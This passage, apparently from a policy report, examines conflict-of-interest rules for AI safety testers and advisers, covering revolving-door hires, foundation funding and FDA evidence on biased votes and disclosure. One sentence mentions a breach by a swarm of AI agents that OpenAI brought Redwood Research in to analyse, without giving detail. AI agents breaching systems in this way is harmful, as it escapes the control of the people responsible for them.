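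The hope of a later job can also influence advice. Many UK AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some call a government "tour of duty", a term that implies they may go back. A tester who wants to work at OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy the company, but also a reason to find serious flaws, because that is a good way to impress a company's safety team.

In the US, Section 208 keeps officials out of matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. The Code of Federal Regulations defines employment to include consulting work. Under certain conditions, it also allows officials to accept travel expenses for a job interview, even from a company that does business with their agency. CAISI could reasonably require testers to report their first conversation with a company about a job, since their interest in the company may begin well before any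 interview.

After officials leave, another criminal law, Section 207 of Title 18, restricts what they can do for a new employer. They can never represent it before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took part personally and substantially as officials. Senior officials also generally can't lobby their old agency for a year. Neither limit stops them from taking the job or advising the company in private.

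As director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly oversaw agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025 and is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*. Section 207 would probably prevent her from representing Anthropic in talks with the government about its testing agreement, but she is free to work on other things.

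There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected the agreements, and OpenAI also signed one, which counts against the idea. But a rule that covers only former officials' contact with the government can't do much about the influence of a possible job while they still work there. A ban on joining any company whose models an official had tested would address that directly, but it would make recruitment harder because it would rule out most of the employers who need a tester's skills. A ban of a few months for senior staff might be a reasonable compromise.

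State advisers can fall entirely outside the federal rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, co-led the state's working group on frontier AI, which published its report in June 2025. In January 2026 he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He left the trust that August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the job includes managing the company's relations with the US government.

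Cuéllar took the job about 14 months after the report, so even a one-year ban wouldn't have stopped him. Such a ban would have delayed his trusteeship, which began seven months after the report, if it covered unpaid or part-time roles. Nothing suggests he expected either position while working on the report. Still, readers judging its advice on regulating AI companies may want to know that one of its leaders now works for one, which they can't learn from any declaration he made in 2025.

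Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted that OpenAI also hired Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, as its head of strategic futures in June 2026. Such moves aren't necessarily bad for safety, since companies also benefit from people who understand governments' concerns.

### British limits on former officials

Britain can restrict the new job itself as well as contact with the government. Rishi Sunak, who set up the AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) set out the conditions, most of which ran for two years from his last day in office:

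- He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic or start any contact with it on the company's behalf.
- He could not advise on bids or contracts connected with the government's work.
- He had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters where his decisions as prime minister would create a conflict.

A further condition, on using privileged information, had no end date. Sunak said he would give the pay to charity.

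The committee concluded that Sunak's job at Anthropic couldn't reasonably be seen as a reward. He had met the company only once, at a meeting with several others, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. He had also been out of office for 14 months, so much of what he knew was out of date. But the restrictions ran for two years from when he left office, so they covered only about his first ten months at Anthropic and ended in July 2026.

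The rules on business appointments apply to both civil servants and ministers, though the conditions can differ. The conditions UK AISI's researchers must accept when they leave for an AI company are not publicly known.

Matt Clifford, who helped build UK AISI's predecessor, was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science, when he joined Anthropic in September 2026 to run its relations with governments outside North America. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that he had planned to keep the ARIA post, although the agency had a commercial licence with Anthropic.

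Officials had assessed the conflict in August and decided that recusal and limits on sharing information were enough. After criticism from MPs, Clifford announced his resignation within a week of the new job becoming public. Nobody accused him of acting improperly. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible, then published the conditions for Clifford's last two months as chair. He had to stay out of decisions that could "directly or indirectly confer a disproportionate benefit on Anthropic". ARIA could not agree any partnerships with the company in that period, and had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

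That wording would work well for testers who used to work at an AI company. Because it covers indirect benefits, it would keep A off a test of an OpenAI model if a bad result would clearly help Anthropic. The American one-year rule doesn't do this. A could still work on tests that affected all developers about equally.

Before Clifford resigned, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. In reply, McDonald defended the safeguards but didn't give an example of such a conflict. The answer should depend on how much of the job would be left after recusal. ARIA also funds neurotechnology and climate research, so its chair could stay out of AI decisions and still have plenty to do. But a UK AISI tester who currently works at Anthropic would have almost nothing left to test.

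## Salaries and grants from philanthropic foundations

Even if Adviser A sold the Anthropic shares and waited out the year after leaving the company, A would still draw a salary from a nonprofit that gets 60% of its budget from one foundation. The foundation doesn't make AI models, so the government would never test its products. But foundations that pay for AI safety work often have strong views about how dangerous AI is, and this foundation's main donor holds lab equity. The rules described in earlier sections differ on whether this money matters.

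### Applying the tests to A's salary

Section 208 applies only if the government's decision would directly and predictably affect A's finances or the nonprofit's. Suppose A advised on an Anthropic model and the model failed its safety test. Anthropic's share price might fall, which would make the donor poorer, and the foundation might then give less. If half the donor's wealth was in Anthropic, a 10% fall in the shares would reduce the donor's wealth by 5%. If the foundation cut its grants in proportion, the nonprofit would lose 3% of its budget. An ethics official would probably consider that effect too indirect to disqualify A.

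The answer changes if the nonprofit has its own money at stake, for example because it is bidding to run the tests or because a donor gave it Anthropic shares. A could accidentally cause this problem by donating the 2,000 shares to the nonprofit instead of selling them, since they would become the employer's financial interest. Section 208 could then keep A away from Anthropic's models until the nonprofit sold the shares.

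The FDA's form covers more, including grants linked to the meeting's topic, and the GAO's description doesn't limit these to grants from companies. If the foundation's grant paid for A's own research on model safety, A should list it. If the money went into the nonprofit's general budget, A might reasonably name only the employer. Either way, officials would apply Section 208 and the appearance test. In the FDA's example of the medical school dean, it mattered whether the university depended on the company's grant. A's nonprofit clearly depends on its foundation, but the foundation isn't a party to the test, so the case for an appearance problem is weaker.

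The IPCC's disclosure form covers more funding sources than its conflict-of-interest policy appears to. The policy's examples of financial interests include "sources of private-sector research support", which most people would take to mean companies. The form covers support from any commercial entity "or other organization with an interest related to the subject", which would include a foundation that campaigns on AI risk. An author who read only the policy might leave out a grant that the form requires. Declaring the grant wouldn't make it a conflict, because the IPCC doesn't count a sincere opinion as a conflict if the author gains nothing from it.

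| Test | Does the foundation's money count? | Would it keep A out? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208 | Only if the decision directly affects A's or the nonprofit's finances | Usually not |
| FDA form | Yes, if the grant is linked to the topic | Not by itself |
| US appearance test | Possibly, under the catch-all clause | Only if a reasonable person would doubt A and the agency refused permission |
| IPCC policy text | Doubtful, because the foundation isn't a company | No, unless A could gain materially |
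| IPCC form | Yes | Not by itself |

Whether A has a conflict of interest depends on what would happen to A's salary if A changed their mind. If the foundation funded the nonprofit because the two already agreed, and would keep paying whatever A concluded, A has at most a bias, which the government can balance with other advisers. If the nonprofit would lose its grant after A told the government that frontier models were safe, A has a personal stake in giving the opposite advice. That is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, even if Section 208 does not cover it. Outsiders can rarely tell which is true, and A may not know either. A should therefore declare the funding, but excluding A because of it would be excessive.

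### Politico's reporting on Open Philanthropy

The best-known dispute about such funding began in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about Open Philanthropy, a funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority.

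The table lists the main grants in the dispute. The fellowship amount comes from *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* by Good Ventures, the donors' own foundation. The other amounts come from Politico.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for work on AI safety | 2017 | $30 million |
| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million |
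| The same centre | 2021 | $42 million |
| Technology policy fellowship, later run by Horizon | January 2022 | $2,869,940 |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million |
| RAND, for research on risks from advanced AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND, for biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

The fellowship attracted the most criticism. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technology experts for government work, paid for fellows in the offices of three senators who were leading work on AI legislation. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. One fellow joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI while the senator was planning a licensing regime for AI companies.

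The arrangement was legal. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows despite the general ban on outside pay for government work. Section 208 applies only to the executive branch, so it doesn't cover fellows in Congress.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. Stretton described the programme as the AI industry placing its staff in Congress and called it a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

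Stretton's rule would end most foundation-funded fellowships, because foundations usually pay for work on subjects they care about. He also describes the programme as though a foundation were part of an industry that it partly wants to restrain. Skaggs's demand is easier to meet, and meeting it would have resolved much of the complaint. Raji objects to bias, which a senator could address by also hiring someone who works on present harms.

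Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from that organisation. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said the organisation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were running the programme as its consultants.

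Politico found an August 2022 document from Open Philanthropy that partly undercuts the claim about screening. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect any particular worldview. Such an advertisement probably attracts people who already agree with the funder, even if the programme doesn't reject those who disagree.

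The two sides also disagreed about who would gain from licensing. Raji thought it would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because few others could meet the requirements. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would impose costs on those companies and so help smaller rivals. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that June, which makes it harder to argue that the fellows were acting for the company. But even if Levine was right, an adviser who owned Anthropic shares would still have a conflict of interest, because they might want to weaken a rule that cost the company money.

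### RAND and the House Science Committee's letter

RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government, had a more direct tie to an AI company. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend both 2023 grants and joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. He also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. A RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff by April 2023.

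RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing RAND's analysis, and that the Open Philanthropy money had no bearing on its recommendations. RAND had reviewed Matheny's trusteeship for conflicts, and Hiday called him a "financially disinterested trustee". If the review was sound, Matheny had no financial conflict, but it is still unclear whether the head of an organisation that advises on AI regulation should help choose the board of a company that the rules would cover. Under the US appearance test, the trusteeship alone would be a covered relationship.

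The question arose at a government AI institute in December 2023, when NIST was setting up the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, and planning a research partnership with RAND. On 14 December the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about the new institute. Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees also signed the letter (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

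The members criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and not announcing a competition for its planned research grants, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico story. They also warned that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy". They noted in their letter "significant disagreement" among experts about how to define or measure AI safety problems, according to a news story reposted by AIPressRoom. A NIST spokesperson said the agency had received the letter and would respond through the appropriate channels. On 19 December NIST asked outside experts and companies for ideas on how to test AI models, though it isn't clear that the letter prompted this.

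These complaints were mainly about how NIST chose its partners and the quality of their research. An open competition would help with both, whatever the applicants' donors believed. NIST could also have asked bidders to describe their funders and their leaders' roles at AI companies, much as the NRC asks contractors about their ties to the companies it regulates.

There may also have been a more conventional conflict. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that RAND had an important advisory role in shaping President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave NIST its new testing work. If so, RAND advised on an order and later stood to receive research money for carrying it out. For any RAND employee who was also a special government employee, that money would be a financial interest of the employer, which Section 208 recognises. This sequence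 is not evidence that RAND shaped the order to get the money.

### Donors and foundation leaders with ties to Anthropic

Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He told Politico in 2023 that he had invested to address the safety of the technology and that any returns would go back into philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake, since worth billions, to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026).

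The transfer dealt with the couple's personal gain, but the nonprofit now owns the shares. If it pays for AI safety research, its grantees will have more money when Anthropic does well. Under Section 208, the nonprofit's Anthropic shares would also count as a financial interest of any special government employee on its staff, but an ethics official can't check whether an adviser works there because the nonprofit's name is secret.

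When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Moskovitz said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. His stake in Anthropic evidently hasn't stopped him from criticising it, but a nonprofit that depends on such a donor might still be more cautious about criticising the company than he is.

The closest family tie was between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's leadership. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy and former chief executive, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Politico reported the marriage, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* confirmed in March 2026 that Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. If Karnofsky had been a federal official in 2023, Section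 208 would have treated Amodei's financial interests as his own. The statute didn't apply to him because he worked for a foundation, and it wouldn't have applied to the researchers his organisation funded either.

Other staff have also linked the two organisations. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members in 2023, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Carlsmith, a researcher who had spent almost seven years at the funder, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was moving to Anthropic to help design its model's character. His disclosure is useful because readers can weigh his earlier work on AI risk with the new job in mind.

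Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relevant family members, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend an independent reviewer or a recusal. The policy discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards. It also bars them from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, but the published summary doesn't mention a ban on owning those shares, like the one the NRC imposes.

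These rules are designed to protect grant decisions from the staff's interests, not to inform governments about what a grantee's donors own. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, discloses some of its ties by name. According to GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures*, Daniela Amodei stays out of its board's decisions about two Anthropic trustees and the organisations they lead. A nonprofit whose employees advise governments could publish a similar page about its largest donors.

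### Giving by Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's listing will probably make such cases much more common. About half of its staff take part in a programme for donating their shares, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each. The seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but they can withdraw their pledges.

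Most of this money hasn't arrived, because the lock-ups also stop many employees from giving away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Not all of it will go to AI safety; global health and animal welfare groups expect a good deal of it.

Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has written that the company's staff could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review its safety claims. The policy requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A large donation from an employee isn't a financial interest in the narrow sense, but a reviewer that relied on such donations would have a reason to stay on good terms with the people it reviewed.

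METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has generally been stricter. Transformer found that the safety nonprofits Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from employees of frontier companies.

Anthropic's matching programme complicates such policies. If a long-serving employee gives $100,000 in shares, Anthropic adds $300,000, or three-quarters of the total. A nonprofit that refuses corporate money but accepts staff donations would have to decide whether to refuse the match.

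An organization may not know who its donors are. Many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Tax filings list the charity that runs the account as the source. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon's largest 2024 grants as $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which run such accounts. The stated purpose of the first was "HEALTH". Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, and these records are consistent with that. But outsiders can't tell from them whose money it was, or whether the donors owned shares in an AI company.

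### Does industry money get less attention?

Defenders of the safety groups can fairly object that industry pays for much of the advice lawmakers get. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that technology companies were helping to pay AI staff in Congress through a science nonprofit. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran the programme, which had six fellows and substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to a passage quoted on belfry.rip. These companies had a much more obvious financial interest in AI legislation than a foundation does.

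Industry groups also pay for travel. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw 2026) describes how a technology nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google and Nvidia. The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules, and some of the aides worked for lawmakers who lead on AI. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Sludge 2026), which relied on congressional gift disclosures, reports that another group, whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, has sent aides to San Francisco and London. The public can therefore identify the group that sponsored an aide's flight more easily than the source of $7.5 million of Horizon's income.

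Reporters have covered industry money too. Politico published its story on the company-funded fellows less than two months after the one on Open Philanthropy. It is hard to measure whether industry money draws less attention overall. The objection is right that a consistent rule should treat both kinds of money alike and, if anything, be stricter with companies, because they can profit directly from the advice. But that is not a reason to exempt foundation money from disclosure.

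Critics reply that too much of the money comes from one place. One observer, quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, called the funding for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". By late 2025 Open Philanthropy had given more than $580 million to build the field of AI safety research, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked others to correct its blind spots.

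This reply is convincing, and it would apply equally to a foundation that thought AI risk was exaggerated. Even if a funder never asks for anything, a researcher risks more by annoying it when it is the main funder in the field than when there are ten possible funders. Concentrated funding also makes it harder to correct for bias by balancing a panel. Five advisers from five nonprofits look like a balanced group, but they may all depend on the same foundation. The UN AI Panel's limit of two members per affiliation wouldn't catch this, because it applies to employers and not to their funders.

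The strongest defence of Coefficient Giving, the main funder, is that nobody else was paying. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that much of the expertise outside companies wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that governments could later hire the people it had trained. Redwood Research, for example, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and OpenAI brought it in the following summer to help analyse a breach by a swarm of AI agents. Zwetsloot similarly hoped government would one day have enough experts of its own to make fellowships like Horizon's unnecessary.

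More donors would reduce the dependence on one foundation. Berger described the potential donors at Anthropic as a collection of individuals and said that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But donors who got rich from the same company share a financial interest, even if their opinions differ. If thousands of Anthropic employees replaced one billionaire as the main source of safety funding, the field would depend more on Anthropic's share price.

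A government body could deal with much of this through its declaration form. The form could ask advisers to name any funder that provides more than a quarter of their employer's budget, and to say whether the employer or that funder's main donors own shares in a frontier AI company. Adviser A would have to name the foundation and, if A knew about them, the donor's shares. The government could still appoint A, but it should choose some of the other advisers from organisations that don't rely on the same foundation.

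## Checking compliance and judging whether the rules work

Conflict-of-interest rules are worth having only if interests sway advice and someone notices when an adviser breaks the rules. The best evidence on whether interests sway advice comes from the FDA. Its committees vote in public, so researchers can compare members' votes with their finances.

### Do members vote for the companies that pay them?

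Peter Lurie and colleagues published one such comparison in the medical journal JAMA in 2006. They reviewed the agendas and transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. Of the members and voting consultants, 28% disclosed a conflict, most often consulting work, a grant or contract, or an investment. Only 1% of committee members had to step aside.

People with any conflict were about 10% more likely to favour the drug under review. "Such a level of bias would never be tolerated in a jury," the researchers wrote (quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2006). But the pattern was weak, and it disappeared when the researchers compared whole meetings. Oddly, among individual voters it was significant for ties to a competitor but not for ties to the drug's own maker. Someone with money in a rival company should want the drug to fail, so perhaps experts who work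 with industry tend to like new drugs.

Without the votes of people with conflicts, most meetings would have been less favourable to the drug, but the majority wouldn't have changed at any of them. The study came from leading critics of the FDA, yet the agency's supporters praised it as proof that the disclosure rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. That is a fair reading for a large committee, where one biased vote rarely decides anything, but the result is less reassuring for an AI institute, where two or three testers may write the verdict on a model.

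*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a larger data set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members who had ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. The last column of the table converts the results into the probability that a member would side with the company on a question where a member with no ties would have a 50% chance of doing so.

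| Member's ties | Odds of siding with the company, relative to a member with no ties | Chance of siding with it |
|---|---|---|
| The drug's maker only | 1.49 | 60% |
| The maker and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| A seat on an advisory board for the maker only | 4.97 | 83% |

The advisory board result doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, because companies probably invite doctors who already like their drugs. The FDA had also screened out people with the worst conflicts, so the study measures only the bias that remained.

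This evidence suggests that, for a test of one company's model, Adviser A's 2,000 Anthropic shares pose a greater conflict-of-interest risk than the same amount spread across several AI companies. Spreading the money wouldn't help with a licensing rule that affected every developer, because all the shares would give A a reason to favor the same outcome.

A third study, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found little significant evidence that FDA advisers vote in their financial interests. Their expertise and links with advocacy groups explained more about how they voted. After an act of Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts, average expertise dropped sharply and members voted for approval more often. If industry money had been the main reason for yes votes, those votes should have become rarer.

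The studies differ on how much bias there is, but none suggests that every tie is equally dangerous. They provide stronger support for strict treatment of close ties to a single company than for excluding everyone who has ever worked with industry.

### Money that arrives after the vote

All three studies looked at interests that members already had. Charles Piller's investigation for Science (2018) also looked at later payments. It used Open Payments, a federal database of drug company payments to doctors, to examine 107 doctors who had advised on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Between 2013 and 2016, 40 of the 107 received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million.

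These payments may have had nothing to do with the votes, since a cardiologist the FDA wants as an adviser is also one drug companies want as a consultant. The sample included only approved drugs, so it had no panels that had turned a drug down for comparison. One of the top earners, Jonathan Halperin, denied that the prospect of money had influenced him, but agreed that expecting a reward could lead people to act badly. The FDA told Science that advisers must disclose a prospective employer but not payments they anticipate.

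Science also compared the FDA's public statements about the 17 highest earners with disclosures the same doctors had made in journal articles. Eleven had acknowledged support from competitors around the time they advised the FDA, and five of them had also received support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had publicly noted none of this and had issued no waivers. It said it couldn't find two advisers' forms, and it refused to release a third adviser's form on privacy grounds. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the advisers had left something out or officials had seen the ties and judged them harmless.

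Ties that run through a nonprofit are even easier to miss. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 FDA meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. The researchers found many of these roles through web searches because nobody had mentioned them at the meeting.

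The FDA may have known about some of them and issued appearance authorizations, which it doesn't publish. But its disclosure form makes them easy to overlook. The section where they should be reported, "Other Involvements," takes up about 2% of the form.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many conflict policies rely heavily on disclosure because, in theory, people can discount advice once they know the adviser's interests. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this theory with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in detail.

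The 147 participants were students, who acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these, estimators could read about this incentive in a large-print note under the suggestion. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

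| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to make up for it. Their guesses in the last group came out close to the true average only because high and low errors cancelled out. Individual guesses were further off than in either of the other groups.

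Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest might make advice more biased. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel less guilty about slanting the advice, which the researchers call moral licensing. The adviser may also exaggerate, expecting the listener to discount the advice.

The experiment had weaknesses. Each group had only about 20 advisers, the stakes were a few dollars, and the drop in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most participants also underestimated the jars, so an inflated suggestion could accidentally be closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, used house prices instead of jars and kept each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds.

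Sunita Sah repeated the main house-price study from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and again found that disclosure made advisers' suggestions more biased. The evidence that disclosure affects listeners is weaker. Sah found little or no sign that it changed their guesses or accuracy, though combining the two studies showed that they were financially worse off with disclosure.

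Other experiments found that disclosure can help. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviewed this work and two earlier experiments. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found that it did so when listeners could punish bad advice.

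Cain and Banker objected that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Real advisers usually have room to believe what suits them. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the objection is convincing for AI safety. If a tester decided that a model's strange behaviour in one test out of 50 wasn't worth reporting, nobody could easily prove the decision wrong, and the tester might sincerely believe it was right.

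Experts don't necessarily make better use of disclosures than students do. Maderer (2019) reports on a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and elsewhere, in which telling journal peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not change their recommendations or their ratings of the research.

So disclosure alone is a poor policy. If Adviser A told a committee about the Anthropic shares and then judged an Anthropic model, the other members might not discount A's opinion enough, and A might feel freer to push it. But listeners in these experiments could only adjust how much weight they gave the advice, whereas an ethics official who reads a declaration can send the adviser out of the room. The UN AI Panel's founding resolution doesn't provide for excluding an adviser this way.

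Public disclosure lets outsiders check advisers for conflicts, another benefit that the experiments didn't measure. Piller couldn't have investigated the FDA's advisers without Open Payments and the journals' disclosure statements. Disclosure may also discourage people from taking on conflicts, since an adviser with nothing to declare looks more trustworthy.

### Who catches violations

Auditors are good at finding gaps in procedure. The GAO reviewed 11 advisory committees at several agencies in 2020 and made nine recommendations, all of which the agencies had carried out by January 2025. For its 2026 audit of the FDA, the GAO relied mainly on published records and interviews with officials. These were enough to count recusals and discover that guidance was missing, but they wouldn't reveal shares that a member had left off a form. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies,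 can examine the forms more closely, as the NRC's did in 2021.

Prosecutors can bring criminal cases under Section 208, but only after someone else has spotted the problem. The Office of Government Ethics publishes surveys of prosecutions under the conflict-of-interest laws, partly to give ethics officials real cases for training. Prosecutors cannot charge conduct covered by a valid waiver. Agencies have been issuing more waivers, according to Campaign Legal Center (2026), an advocacy group.

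The same group found that officials never filed 418 of the public financial reports due in 2025, up from 110 the year before. Among special government employees who must file publicly, compliance fell from 100% to 82%. When a report is missing, nobody can check whether the official had a conflict. These figures leave out confidential filers, who include most outside advisers.

Outsiders can ask for the reports and waivers that exist, but they may not get them. Campaign Legal Center (2025) had received no answer to most of its requests for ethics records on 117 officials at ten agencies, and asked the Office of Government Ethics to investigate whether the agencies were breaking the law. Courts can order agencies to release records, but usually only after a long lawsuit, as in the case against the National Security Commission on AI.

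That leaves much of the checking to journalists and academics. They found Satoru Tanaka's undeclared payments in Japan and Eric Schmidt's AI investments, and they can publish without an agency's permission. But they tend to look at famous people and can't see private shareholdings, so a junior tester with $200,000 in an unlisted AI company could go unnoticed for years.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

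Governments can also use conflict rules to remove advisers they disagree with. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises on who should get approved vaccines and when. He had said the committee was full of conflicts of interest, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members*.

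Kennedy had claimed in January that 97% of the members had conflicts. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traced the figure to a 2009 audit of forms that advisers across the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had submitted in 2007. The figure concerned omissions on the forms, which are not conflicts in themselves. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, reported instead that he was citing a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Both documents were at least 16 years old when he made the claim.

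Kanter and colleagues compared attendance lists with reported conflicts at 99 of the voting meetings Kennedy's committee held between 2000 and 2024, and did the same for 86 meetings of the FDA's own vaccine committee. The average share of members of Kennedy's committee reporting a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. Between 2016 and 2024 it averaged 6.2%, or fewer than one person at a typical meeting of about 14 voting members. Most of those conflicts were research support. Less than 1% of members reported consulting income, shares or royalties.

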